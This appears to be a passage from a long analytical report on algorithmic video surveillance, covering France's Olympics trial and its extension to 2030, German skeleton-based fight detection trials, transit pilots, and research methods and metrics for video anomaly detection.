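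The committee judged the software's operational value "limited but real". It argued that counting interventions is too harsh a measure, because an operator who checks a scene and finds nothing wrong still contributes to prevention. That is partly true, but it applies to any alert, including the 25,639 that the Cannes officers checked. The types of incident that led to interventions are stronger evidence. Nearly all the interventions that the committee describes were for intrusions, and it rated the software most useful for intrusions and wrong-way movement, especially at night. It saw less value so far for density, surges and abandoned objects, even though density alerts were mostly correct. Staff had fairly high hopes for the software and trusted it despite the results.

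### Why the numbers were so low

The committee's main explanation is that the Olympics were a poor place to test the software. Organisers wanted to keep risk as low as possible, so they relied on police, soldiers, private guards, transport staff and volunteers, who filled the venues and usually saw a problem before a camera operator could. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, one camera watched a side entrance where police officers were already checking everyone. The software proved less useful during the Games, for which Parliament had approved it, than at ordinary concerts and matches.

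Vaires-sur-Marne was the exception among the police sites, with a large closed zone on an uninhabited island near the competition site. The zone had no permanent patrol, but officers on bicycles could reach it fairly quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they set off. The police made their only intervention there.

SNCF followed the same logic in choosing its stations, leaving out those near the Stade de France, which had plenty of officers, and those where nobody could arrive in time. If someone is crossing the tracks and the nearest guard is several minutes away, a correct alert achieves nothing. The software is therefore most useful in places with few staff on site but some close by, and there may not be many of those. RATP had enough staff to respond and reportedly halved the time it took to intervene after an alert.

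Short preparation time made the problems worse. The decrees came out in August and October 2023, and the suppliers learned in December that they had won, which left about four months for tests before the Games. Because the law allowed the software only for the security of a qualifying event, staff could not run it in an ordinary week to find faults. The early police tests lasted less than three days each. Cannes had four days to set up for the festival, since an officer representing the interior ministry had to be present.

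Later events in Cannes went better, and the Christmas market went best because it lasted long enough for staff to readjust the settings. The software did not learn in use, so the committee attributes the improvement to better camera positions and settings and closer work with the supplier. The city also raised the alert thresholds, which staff described as decisive. This made the job bearable, but higher thresholds reduce the number of alerts even if the software is no better at finding real events.

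The same doubt applies to the best precision figures. SNCF reported 100% precision for density during the Olympics, based on five alerts. Users often set the density limit so high that few crowds could reach it, which favours precision over recall. At the Cannes festival, no crowd reached the limit. RATP's surge detector raised only one alert before the Olympics, at a Taylor Swift concert, and none during them.

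How much they reduced recall is unknown, because users seldom looked for missed events. The committee asked several times for people to review a sample of the footage independently, but only some users did, on a few occasions. It would also have liked staff to stage incidents, for instance by leaving a bag or walking into a closed zone.

SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no incident that the software should have caught. But when crowding became a problem at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras with a density setting had a view of it. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in the closed zone. The police checked whether there had been other patrols only after the committee asked. There had been none, which is encouraging, but two patrols are too few to estimate recall.

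### The dispute over civil liberties

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the system "as it stands" did not infringe civil liberties, either in its design or in the way the four users ran it. That finding applies to software that looked for eight kinds of event, did not identify people and needed a new permit every month. The committee found compliance with the required procedures broadly satisfactory. It also found the public poorly informed, though interested, and was puzzled that so few people had any reaction to report. It declined to recommend whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent, which it regarded as a political choice.

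The Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles complaints against public bodies, warned in December 2024 that, in practice, people could not challenge a prefect's monthly permit before the judge who hears urgent cases. A permit covering one weekend's concerts may well expire before anyone can get a hearing. Deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise cited her warning in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL54* and proposed that prefects publish each permit at least a month before the software goes live. This would meet the objection with little harm to security, since organisers usually know the dates of matches and concerts long in advance.

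In a June 2024 opinion, the CNCDH, France's national human rights commission, doubted that human control was an effective safeguard. It argued that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations, so operators end up carrying out the software's decisions more than checking them. The committee agreed that operators' independence was important.

The trial showed little sign of such deference. RATP's operators passed on only 14 of 2,085 alerts. Neither product marked what had triggered an alert, so operators had to judge the picture for themselves. But operators who see hundreds of trivial alerts have good reason to be sceptical, and they might defer more to a system that was usually right. SNCF added a two-hour ethics module to its training on its own initiative, while the Paris police gave no specific training on civil liberties, saying that every officer's basic training covers them.

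In a dossier for members of parliament on the Olympics bill, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2023) called for a ban on the technology. It argued that nobody could show the software to be proportionate or strictly necessary for the Games, and it opposed legalising the technology one use at a time. The evaluation partly supports this argument, because it is hard to maintain that the Games needed the software if it found fewer than a dozen or so incidents that staff would have missed. The committee would answer that so many police were present that nobody could judge from the Games how useful the software is in normal conditions. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also means that the trial did not establish that using it elsewhere is necessary.

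The association also predicted that a temporary measure for the Olympics would continue after the Games. The Conseil d'État had approved the original bill partly because it limited the trial "in time and space", and both limits have since changed.

### From March 2025 to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains, in a submission on another case, that the Council found the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the bill as first introduced. The Council ruled only on procedure, not on whether the software was acceptable. The original authorisation had expired on 31 March, so the decision left the trial without a legal basis.

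The government next revived the trial in article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° CL7*, proposed for the Socialist group to delete the article, which they said would add two years, but the amendment failed. La France insoumise proposed a permanent ban in all places. Its deputies pointed out, in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL52*, that the Conseil d'État had called the system unprecedented in France and a possible threat to privacy. The Human Rights League, in LDH's *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), warned that the bill's security measures would seriously violate fundamental freedoms.

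Supporters mostly argued that the first trial had been too short. The Senate's law committee had already called for "extra time" in the title of its review, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*. In the debate on article 35, a deputy told an Assemblée nationale committee that the 2024 Games had shown a shortage of time, and gave video analytics as the first example. A more cautious parliamentary study for the Assemblée nationale noted that the lessons of Paris would not fully apply to the Winter Games. The official evaluation gives the argument about time good support, since results improved as staff gained experience. This justifies a longer test, but one that would settle the matter only if users also measured what the software misses.

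The bill became law on 20 March 2026, almost a year after the first trial ended, and extended the experiment to 2027. Within months Parliament was extending it again through a new bill on public disorder, known by the acronym RIPOST. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) describes article 19 as prolonging the trial and widening its scope.

The article was dropped from the bill in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, where its supporters tabled amendments to restore it. One stated that the trial's purposes would stay strictly the same. Another, from the right-wing UDR group, called the software "operationally useful", a more favourable assessment than that of the official evaluation.

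The final text, which the Sénat published in July 2026, lets the trial run until 31 December 2030. As supporters promised, its purposes are still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. The ban on biometric identification also remains, and the software may still only detect predetermined events in real time. Besides events and the transport serving them, the law now covers buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to these risks, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, and their surroundings. The interior minister decides which places are on the list of exposed sites.

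The length of a permit depends on the place:

| Where the software runs | Longest permit |
|---|---|
| Events, their surroundings and transport | One month, renewable |
| Listed places at permanent risk | As long as the permit for the CCTV system itself |
| Listed places at risk in exceptional circumstances | As long as these should last, up to three months, renewable |
| Cameras on drones | As long as the permit for the drone flight |

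The authorities must suspend a permit as soon as its conditions no longer apply. But at a place at permanent risk that may never happen, so software could run there every day until the end of 2030, far longer than a concert or three weeks of Olympic competition. This would at least allow enough time to calibrate the software, and it would give operators the long stretches of ordinary footage that the first trial lacked.

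The Constitutional Council upheld almost the whole law that summer, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The extension is now article 50 of law no. 2026-798. The association fears near-permanent surveillance in any French city, noting that prefects had already found a serious enough risk at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches. At the last stage, a joint committee of the two houses removed a proposal to legalise similar software in supermarkets.

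In early September 2026, the list of places and the suppliers were still unknown, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue. No results seem to have been published from any use of the software after the committee's study period, which ended before the last tests of early 2025. The new law moves the date in its official evaluation paragraph from 2027 to 2030, so Parliament may have to wait until the experiment is nearly over to learn whether the software works better in everyday use.

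## Recognising fights and falls from body movement

The French list of eight events did not include fights, but they are the main target in Mannheim and Hamburg. Rules about zones and time limits are little help in detecting fights, because two people can stand close together for many reasons. The software has to judge how people move. It first uses pose estimation to reduce each person to a moving skeleton of joints, then uses action recognition to classify the movement.

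### From joints to a score

A common skeleton format has 17 points: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A neural network, trained on photographs in which people have marked these points, estimates where each one lies in the frame and how certain the estimate is. Some systems first draw a box around each person and look for the points inside it. Others find all the points in the picture and then group them by person, which is faster in a crowd but can assign one person's arm to someone else. A tracker links each person's skeletons from frame to frame.

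The classifier then receives a short sequence of skeletons. Each skeleton has 17 points, with three numbers per point (horizontal position, vertical position and certainty), so two seconds of video at ten frames a second produces 1,020 numbers per person. If the system uses only skeletons, the classifier receives no other information about that person.

Developers train the classifier on movement sequences that people have labelled "punch", "kick", "fall" or "none of these", adjusting the network until the right label usually gets the highest score. In use, the classifier scores each new sequence for every label. If the score for "punch" exceeds the threshold, the operator gets an alert. The software then moves forward a few frames and repeats the calculation.

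A classifier of this kind can only assign the labels it was trained on. If it has no label for hugs, it has to divide a hug's score between "strangling" and "none of these". If a hug scores 0.55 for strangling, setting the threshold high enough to ignore it will also suppress any real strangling that scores below the threshold.

### What the skeleton leaves out

Senior Hamburg police officers said that the software they were testing had mistaken hugs for strangling, and had also reacted to children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying down on the ground. The sociologist Philipp Knopp, of Chemnitz University of Technology, interviewed the officers and reported the results to a committee of Berlin's state parliament in June 2026 (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026).

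The limits of skeleton data explain most of these mistakes. A skeleton does not include a ball, so a child shooting at goal appears only as a person swinging a leg, perhaps towards another child. The 17-point format stops at the wrists, so it cannot show whether a hand is gripping a throat or resting on a shoulder. A dancer's arms may move much like a fighter's, and the classifier has no audio to help tell them apart. A person running for a bus may move exactly like a person running away. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the same hearing that the software is being asked to recognise meaning and intention, for which no sensor exists.

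When two people embrace or grapple, their bodies may also hide half their joints from the camera, so the software has to estimate where those joints are. heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol* reports that the Hamburg system has also made the opposite mistake, classifying fights as hugs. This error is more serious because the system sends no alert about the fight.

The camera angle also affects how much of a punch is visible. If a fist travels 0.6 metres at an angle θ to the camera's line of sight, it moves 0.6 × sin θ metres across the camera's view. At 96 pixels per metre, a punch thrown sideways to the camera moves the wrist 58 pixels. One thrown almost straight at the camera, at 10 degrees, moves it only 10 pixels, which is hard to tell from the normal jitter in the estimated joints. A quick punch may also last only a quarter of a second, which is two to three frames at ten frames a second.

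Someone who collapses usually reaches the ground faster than someone who chooses to lie down, so the software can look for falls by measuring how quickly the hips drop and whether the person moves afterwards. But a person who is losing consciousness may slide slowly down a wall, and someone who falls behind a parked van comes into view already on the ground. The software must then rely on the final posture, which is the same whether the person has had a heart attack or is asleep. People who sleep outdoors will trigger many of the alerts based on posture alone. Fall detection was also the weakest function in the French trial.

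### Mannheim's scripted fights

The longest German trial began in Mannheim in December 2018. The city and its police work with Fraunhofer IOSB, the research institute that develops the software. The partners had no suitable public dataset to train it on, so in 2020 they filmed 136 scripted scenes, according to the state interior ministry's answers to members of parliament in *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023). The software also learns from real alerts that police observers confirm. Markus Müller, who leads the Mannheim and Hamburg projects for Fraunhofer, told the Berlin hearing that the software trains on real assaults, but he did not mention the scripted scenes.

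Scripted fights are a poor substitute for real ones when training a classifier. Actors know when a punch is coming and take care not to hurt each other. In real fights, people cling to each other's jackets, fall over and get pulled apart by friends. A small set of scenes also covers few combinations of camera height, light and crowd. The classifier may learn some habit of the actors that has nothing to do with violence, and testing it on more scenes from the same script would not reveal the problem.

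Demonstrations for politicians have the same weakness. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat member of the Berlin parliament, described one he had seen in Stuttgart, in which a man drew a huge knife and ran through a crowd. The software directed officers to him, and they disarmed him within 60 seconds. Marx replied that the scene was staged and the actions were unmistakable, whereas on an ordinary day in Berlin people block the camera's view of each other and rain, shadows and low sun spoil the picture.

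Five years after the Mannheim trial began, the software still played no part in everyday police work there. The project used its alerts only for development, and human observers did the watching. Between January and October 2023, the observers noticed 552 incidents of interest to the police, who intervened immediately in 334. Of these interventions, 185 concerned suspected crimes, 22 concerned minor offences, and the other 127 were for things like drunkenness and medical emergencies. Müller says his software is trained to recognise only kicking, punching and strangling, so even a perfect version would miss many of the situations in which Mannheim's observers send help.

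The ministry called the system's results "very reliable and robust" but gave no figures to support this. No false-alarm or missed-event rate was available, because nobody logged the alerts in a standard form. Mannheim was well placed to measure both rates. Its observers were already recording incidents, and the project could have checked which of those on the connected cameras the software had also found. Aussiedlerbote's *Police* reports that only a small number of the city's roughly 70 cameras were connected, so there may have been few such incidents.

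The state extended the project by three years, to November 2026, and expects a final evaluation with scientific involvement in early 2027. Müller blames much of the delay on the pandemic, when his team could not enter police headquarters even to update the software. The software was still in development as of March 2025.

In surveys of Mannheim residents by Heidelberg University's criminology institute, the share who said the video surveillance made them feel safer rose from 51% in 2020 to 58% in 2022/23. The software was not yet in operational use, so residents were judging cameras watched by people, and the surveys cannot show whether the software makes anyone safer.

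### Eleven incidents at Hansaplatz

In July 2023, Hamburg police connected software trained in Mannheim to four existing cameras to find out whether it would work elsewhere. The cameras cover Hansaplatz, a square near the main station where many homeless people spend their time. Euro Security describes the approach as "digitally skeletonising" the people on camera. The project was to last six months, with three for planning and three for testing, and no extra training on local footage.

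The software found eleven incidents that the police considered relevant, but sources differ on how many alerts it issued. *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)* (Botta, Kammerer and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hamburg government document for a total of 1,140 in two months. Knopp reports more than 1,000 irrelevant alerts in three months, and Marx reports 1,400 alerts in all. Precision was therefore about 1% by the first count and 0.8% by Marx's.

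Hamburg's interior ministry still considered the test a success. A spokesperson said the added value of detecting dangerous situations early "can be considered a given", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*. One of the cases was a dangerous assault. The ministry's claim may be reasonable, because 1,140 alerts come to only 12 a day over three months, or 19 a day over two, far fewer than in Cannes. Glancing at a screen a hundred times might be worthwhile if it stopped a serious assault that nobody would otherwise have seen. But the published figures do not include how many of the eleven incidents officers would have noticed anyway, or how many incidents the software missed.

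Even the 1% figure is uncertain. Knopp told the hearing that the Hamburg police do not consider the numbers particularly valid. Officers had to sort alerts into "relevant to the police", "irrelevant" and "technically relevant", and he suggested that the police should define these categories properly. To label an alert "technically relevant", an officer has to guess what the software might reasonably have reacted to. Knopp's team could not check the sorting because the police did not let them sit with the observers.

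Hamburg's data protection authority describes the test less favourably than the ministry does. Its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (HmbBfDI, 2026) reports that there were too many false alarms and that officers often could not see any danger in the scenes the software had flagged. The authority relays the explanation that the test environment was limited and the evaluation only checked samples. Another plausible reason is that a model trained in Mannheim did not transfer well to a different square.

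The police chose to expand the project and retrain the software. In 2025 they added the software at Hachmannplatz, beside the main station, and section 37a, a new provision of Hamburg's police data law, expressly allowed them to train and test IT systems with their own data. Officers now pick out useful scenes by hand, such as unusual weather, difficult light and false detections, and send the video to Fraunhofer. They sent the first clips on 8 January 2026. The project was due to end on 31 August 2026 with a full evaluation.

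Local training should help with shadows and camera angles, and with enough labelled hugs the classifier may learn to recognise them better. The skeleton data would still not include objects such as a football, though developers could add a separate detector for them. Botta and colleagues warn that the software's need for data may itself create pressure to install it in more places, whether or not the police need it there.

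Some people at Hansaplatz already feel that they are part of an experiment. A social worker told Knopp's team that "something is permanently being trained" there. According to the interviews, even sitting with one's legs dangling can set off an unwanted alert. Others welcomed the software, but most of them did not think the police were watching people like them.

### Station platforms in London and Hamburg

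From 2022 to 2023, Transport for London tested software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. There were too few examples of aggression to train the software on, so it detected raised arms instead. Documents that Transport for London released to the magazine WIRED show that the software generated more than 44,000 alerts of many kinds, of which station staff received 19,000 in real time.

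Raised arms are easy to detect from a skeleton, but passengers also raise them to wave, stretch or point at a departure board, and a kick or a shove may not involve raised arms. Transport for London does not appear to have published a false-alarm or missed-event rate for aggression. The total of 44,000 does not indicate either rate, since it also includes much simpler events such as fare evasion.

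Hamburg's underground operator started its own pilot in 2025. According to Hamburger Hochbahn's *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2026), the software looks for people on the track, people lying down, crowding on the platform and physical fights, and the control room checks every alert. The company first tested whether its existing cameras would work with the software, then installed new ones, which had "considerable advantages", at Barmbek and Baumwall stations. It also ran tests at a third station, Berliner Tor.

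The company, which has 93 underground stations, calls the results promising and plans to add Landungsbrücken in 2026 and the southern part of the main station in 2027. Its July 2026 announcement does not include the number of alerts, false alarms or missed events. The company says the software needs more training before it is a reliable help, and that control-room procedures also have to change. Passengers could not tell that the tests were taking place, which the company seems to present as an advantage.

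### How anonymous is a stick figure?

Supporters of skeleton-based software say it protects privacy. Müller told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that a stick figure has no identity, sex, skin colour, origin or religion, and is therefore "completely anonymous". He also argued that this level of data protection is impossible without AI, because ordinary cameras record people going about their daily business as well as mass brawls, and something has to separate the two.

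A classifier that receives only joint positions cannot flag someone as suspicious because of their skin colour or clothes. But an earlier network has to find the joints in the original picture, and it may do so less accurately for some people than for others, for instance if its training images included few wheelchairs. Movement itself can also reveal information about a person. Knopp said that nobody yet knows how the software treats people with disabilities or mental illness.

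It is wrong to call the whole system "anonymous". The camera films the person before the software draws the skeleton, and the police keep the footage for 72 hours in Mannheim and up to a month in Berlin. Marx pointed out that the time stamp is enough to match any stick figure with the recording. The operator who receives an alert also has to look at the real picture for the human check to serve any purpose.

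His second objection would hold even if the police deleted the video, because people can be recognised by their gait and a sequence of skeletons preserves much of it. Marx said that a long-serving Fraunhofer employee had described this risk in a doctoral thesis. Making the match would require a separate program and a reference recording of the person. The skeletons are not anonymous, even though Berlin's ban on automated remote biometric identification makes gait recognition unlawful there.

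Training weakens the claim further because it uses personal data. Hamburg sends Fraunhofer video of real people, which the institute may keep until the project ends. The city's data protection authority had no serious objection, partly because access is sensibly limited to a few vetted staff. It also accepted Fraunhofer's assurance that nobody could in practice reconstruct the clips from the trained model.

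A more modest version of Müller's argument is that operators could leave their screens blank until the software raises an alert, so that nobody watches the thousands of people who do nothing of interest. Mannheim's public order department hopes for something like this. But it would only work if the software missed very little, and in 2023 Mannheim's observers were still watching the live pictures. Until they can stop, the software adds analysis to ordinary video surveillance without replacing any of it. Mannheim's system does protect privacy by blurring building fronts and lawns so heavily that observers cannot see into windows, but this blurring is separate from the stick figures.

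Masking faces has similar limits. Heise online reports that the software in Bremen's trams pixelates faces before an image reaches the control room but leaves clothing, skin colour and sex visible. A recorder on board keeps the unaltered video for 72 hours in case the police need it.

### Berlin's new power and the evidence of June 2026

Berlin changed its police law in December 2025. Section 24e now allows permanent video surveillance of places the police classify as high-crime, and lets software analyse the footage for patterns of behaviour. Section 24a allows the same in and around endangered buildings, including government offices, if there are factual indications that crimes may take place there, even without an immediate danger.

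The law forbids the software from triggering official action by itself, and officers must look at the pictures or the scene before they act against anyone. It also bans remote biometric identification and the use of the footage to test or train programs for it. Another provision, section 42d, does allow police data to be used to train other AI systems. Behaviour analysis currently covers crimes in general, as well as accidents. Botta and colleagues want the law to restrict it to concrete dangers to life, limb or liberty.

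The German federal government states in *Rechtsgrundlagen, Einsatzpraxis und Kontrollmechanismen polizeilicher Überwachungstechnologien* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that federal police cameras at railway stations and airports work without AI. It says it would propose a specific law before introducing live analysis.

Berlin planned to start at Kottbusser Tor by August 2026 and at the Warschauer Brücke, a busy bridge beside a railway station, by the end of the year. Analysis at Kottbusser Tor did not begin until late October. The budget for these high-crime places is about €2.5 million for equipment and €2.1 million for running costs up to 2030, according to Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026). A separate trial at two government buildings and the Jewish Museum is due to begin testing in December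 2026. The city expects to need up to nine more IT staff but no more police officers, although Botta and colleagues had criticised the law for lacking a plan to get officers to a fight in time.

At the hearing, the police made their strongest case for using the technology to protect buildings. Police president Barbara Slowik Meisel said almost 600 officers were guarding embassies and other sites, and she saw few alternatives to technology. Protecting buildings is a reasonable use for simple intrusion alerts, but it does little to justify analysing everyone's movements at a busy junction. Vasili Franco, a Green member, drew a similar distinction and asked the government to concentrate on buildings.

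Müller was more cautious about the software's abilities than some of the politicians. He said it might bring a patrol within a minute or two, before someone on the ground gets kicked in the head, but it will not prevent the first punch. It also would not react to a man walking through a shopping street with a rifle, because nobody has trained it to, though his team hopes to train it to recognise the movement of raising a gun. He rejected the idea of detecting "atypical" behaviour, which he doubts anyone can define.

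Müller and the police president, Slowik Meisel, seemed to disagree about crowds. Asked about the Warschauer Brücke, where hundreds of people cross at a time, Müller said that the system would not capture everything and that more cameras might help. Slowik Meisel expected suspicious behaviour to stand out better in a stream of people all moving the same way. That may be true of someone walking against the flow, but Müller's caution is more convincing for a punch thrown in the middle of the crowd, where most of the body joints are hidden.

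Marx estimated how many false alarms the software could raise at Alexanderplatz, another of Berlin's planned sites. Media reports had said that the police wanted three out of four alerts to be real. He assumed 100,000 passers-by a day and between 100 and 1,000 real incidents. Even if the software caught every incident, it could raise only 33 false alarms a day with 100 incidents and 333 with 1,000, or at most one for every 300 harmless scenes. Marx said that research on real footage falls far short of this accuracy. His assumption of at least 100 incidents a day is also generous, because fewer incidents would mean a lower limit on false alarms.

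Knopp pointed out that cameras need clear lines of sight, so trees planted for shade, benches and sheltered corners become obstacles. Niklas Schrader of the Left party asked whether high-crime places would now be exempt from Berlin's law on planting thousands of new trees. Senator Iris Spranger answered that she did not think anyone would plant trees in the cameras' line of sight.

The police have not settled how they will train the software, but their chief digital officer, Oliver Türpe, described the likely method. Officers would mark each alert as relevant or not and give a reason, and only those scenes would go into the training data. The software would therefore learn from its false alarms but not from the fights it missed, because a missed fight produces no alert to mark.

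The same gap would affect any evaluation based on alerts alone. Slowik Meisel said that the police would evaluate the system themselves, and Spranger left open whether to commission an outside report later. The police president added that if 99.9% of alerts turned out to be false, they would have to discuss whether the system was worthwhile. At Hansaplatz, about 99% of alerts had been of no use to the police.

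## Detecting unusual events without a list

Rules and action classifiers find only the events that somebody chose in advance. Mannheim's software, for example, would not react to a man with a rifle. Anomaly detection software is meant to fill that gap. It learns what a scene normally looks like and raises an alert when the footage differs from that.

What is normal depends on place and time. Running is ordinary in a park but odd in a restricted area, and a crowd that is normal outside a nightclub at one in the morning would be strange there at seven. *ESOM* (2026) presents a test set built around such differences, including videos of pets entering meeting rooms, which are abnormal under one definition and normal under another. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) doubt that anyone can define normal behaviour to cover every case. Researchers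 have nevertheless trained systems to learn what is normal from uneventful footage, or to tell normal from abnormal using labelled videos. Most recently, they have tried asking a general AI model to judge.

### Predicting the next frame

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, trained a neural network only on footage in which nothing unusual happens. The network learns to generate a fifth frame from the four before it, closely matching the real one in brightness, edges and movement. It then predicts frames throughout a new video in the same way. It should accurately predict frames of people strolling along a path, because the training footage is full of them. When a bicycle appears or two men fight, the prediction is blurred.

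To score a frame, the software averages the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. This is the mean squared error (MSE). It then converts the error to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for better predictions, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 within each video:

```
PSNR = 10 × log10(peak² / MSE)
       peak = the highest pixel value in the predicted frame

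score = (PSNR of this frame − lowest PSNR in the video)
        / (highest PSNR in the video − lowest PSNR in the video)
```

Suppose the peak is 1 and the error is 0.0001 for the best-predicted frame, 0.001 for the worst, and 0.0004 for a frame with a cyclist. The PSNR values are 40, 30 and 34, so the cyclist's frame scores (34 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 0.4. The software treats frames that score below a chosen threshold as abnormal.

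The rescaling doesn't suit live use because it needs the video's highest and lowest values, which aren't available until the video ends. It also gives every video a frame that scores 0, even if nothing unusual happens, so a threshold on this score would produce at least one alert per video. A live system would need a threshold on the PSNR itself, which is likely to shift with the light and the number of people in view.

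An older method compresses and reconstructs each frame instead of predicting the next one. The scoring is the same, and *Convolutional Transformer based Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Networks for Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives a single formula for reconstruction and prediction errors. Liu and colleagues object that a powerful network may reconstruct abnormal scenes as well as normal ones, so the error would not distinguish them. Prediction also misses some events. They suggest that the movement of a pickpocket walking away from a victim would stand out, but this seems optimistic because a competent pickpocket walks normally.

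### Learning from whole videos

Sultani and colleagues trained their network on abnormal videos as well as normal ones. Marking the exact start and end of every incident takes a long time, so people only labelled each training video as a whole. The software cuts every video into the same number of segments, and the network gives each segment a score. Training then compares an abnormal video with a normal one, using a formula called a multiple-instance ranking loss:

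```
loss = max(0, 1 − A + N) + w1 × jumps + w2 × total

A     = highest segment score in the abnormal video
N     = highest segment score in the normal video
jumps = sum of squared differences between neighbouring
        segments of the abnormal video
total = sum of all segment scores in the abnormal video
w1, w2 = small weights
```

The first part of the loss shrinks as the top score in the abnormal video rises above the top score in the normal one. The other two parts keep the scores from jumping about and keep most of them low, since an incident usually takes up only a little of the video. Take two invented videos of four segments each:

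| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal video | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Normal video | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A is 0.7 and N is 0.4, so the first part is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The jumps come to 0.42 and the total to 1.3. With both weights at 0.01, the loss is about 0.717. Training raises the score of segment 3 in the abnormal video and lowers the score of segment 2 in the normal one. If they reach 0.9 and 0.1, the highest score in the normal video becomes segment 3's 0.2, and the first part falls to 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3.

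However, no label marks segment 3 as the one containing the crime. If that segment shows a police car arriving after a robbery, the network will learn to react to police cars. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, note that this kind of training favours conspicuous events and background clues, and tends to miss subtle incidents. The training also reintroduces a list of sorts, because somebody has to decide which abnormal videos to collect.

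### Test footage and the area under the curve

Sultani and colleagues built UCF-Crime, a dataset of 1,900 surveillance videos lasting 128 hours in total. Half of the videos contain anomalies, which fall into 13 kinds, including robbery, fighting, arson and arrest. To find these, ten people searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages and discarded any video in which the anomaly was unclear. The anomalies are therefore incidents that were plain to see and that somebody thought worth uploading, which probably makes them easier to detect than most of what a street camera records.

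ShanghaiTech has 437 clips from 13 scenes on a university campus. Its training clips are all normal, and the abnormal events in its test clips include cyclists, skateboarders, vehicles and sudden movements. CHAD, the Charlotte Anomaly Dataset, has sharper pictures and a higher frame rate. Abnormal events are far more common in such datasets than on real cameras. In Ped2, an older dataset filmed on a walkway, 82% of the test frames are abnormal. A detector's precision falls as events become rarer, so *Cerberus* (2025) adds versions of its test sets with only 5% and 1% abnormal frames.

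Most papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The prediction method of Liu and colleagues had an AUC of 95.4% on Ped2 and 72.8% on ShanghaiTech, where an earlier reconstruction network scored 60.9%.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not help in choosing a threshold. Suppose normal frames from one camera score between 0.1 and 0.3 and abnormal ones between 0.4 and 0.6, while every score from a second camera is 0.4 higher. The AUC is 100% for each camera, but a threshold of 0.35, which separates normal from abnormal frames perfectly on the first, would flag every frame from the second.

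A detector can also have a high AUC but poor precision. In *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, Song and Lee (2026) tested a detector that had an AUC of 85% but an average precision of 37% on one surveillance dataset. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) lists the choice of threshold among the open problems in deploying these systems.

### From one camera to the next

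Researchers usually train and test detectors on the same scenes. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, also tested one on unfamiliar scenes. The software compared each frame with the five most similar frames in a collection of normal footage, and the more it differed from them, the higher it scored. The average AUC was 70% when the normal footage came from the same test set and 50%, no better than guessing, when it came from another. The detector had learned what one place looked like, so ordinary frames from a new place also scored high. The image network with the best results on familiar scenes lost the most on unfamiliar ones.

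At a threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal frames, the typical detector wrongly flagged about 31,900 frames an hour. Rashidi assumed ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so flagging nine frames in ten at random would have done about as well. A real system would merge neighbouring frames into one alert, but that would not help when the detector is flagging nearly all the time. The detectors were deliberately simple, analysing still frames and ignoring movement, so a better method might transfer better, but the drop was almost identical with a second way of scoring.

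One remedy is to train a separate model for every camera. Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues (2026) did this in *YUTELA* with 31 existing cameras at a college, a nightlife complex, a market and an arts centre. Their system ran continuously for 170 hours, reducing people to skeletons and scoring how unusual their movements were. Once a camera had supplied about a million frames with usable skeletons, a central server retrained that camera's model on recent footage that the software itself had classed as normal.

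The system worked technically. The server retrained models 101 times, which used less than 7% of one graphics card's time. Busy cameras at the nightlife complex needed a new model every 19 hours on average, compared with 55 hours at the college. When the researchers triggered test events on site at busy times, alerts arrived after 7 to 15 seconds on average. At its slowest that week, the system took 37 seconds to process the video, and at three of the four sites it sometimes processed fewer than three frames a second per camera.

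Nobody measured whether retraining made the models better at detecting unusual events. The researchers acknowledge that if the software misses a fight outside the nightclub, the fight goes into the next round of training data as normal behaviour. After enough missed fights, the model may stop reacting to them at all. The French rule against software that keeps learning avoids this risk, but under it a model of normal behaviour would soon go out of date.

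### Asking a multimodal model

A multimodal model needs no local training. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD into clips of one to three seconds. They prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer 1 or 0 for whether each clip showed abnormal human behaviour. A clip counted as abnormal if any of its frames was abnormal.

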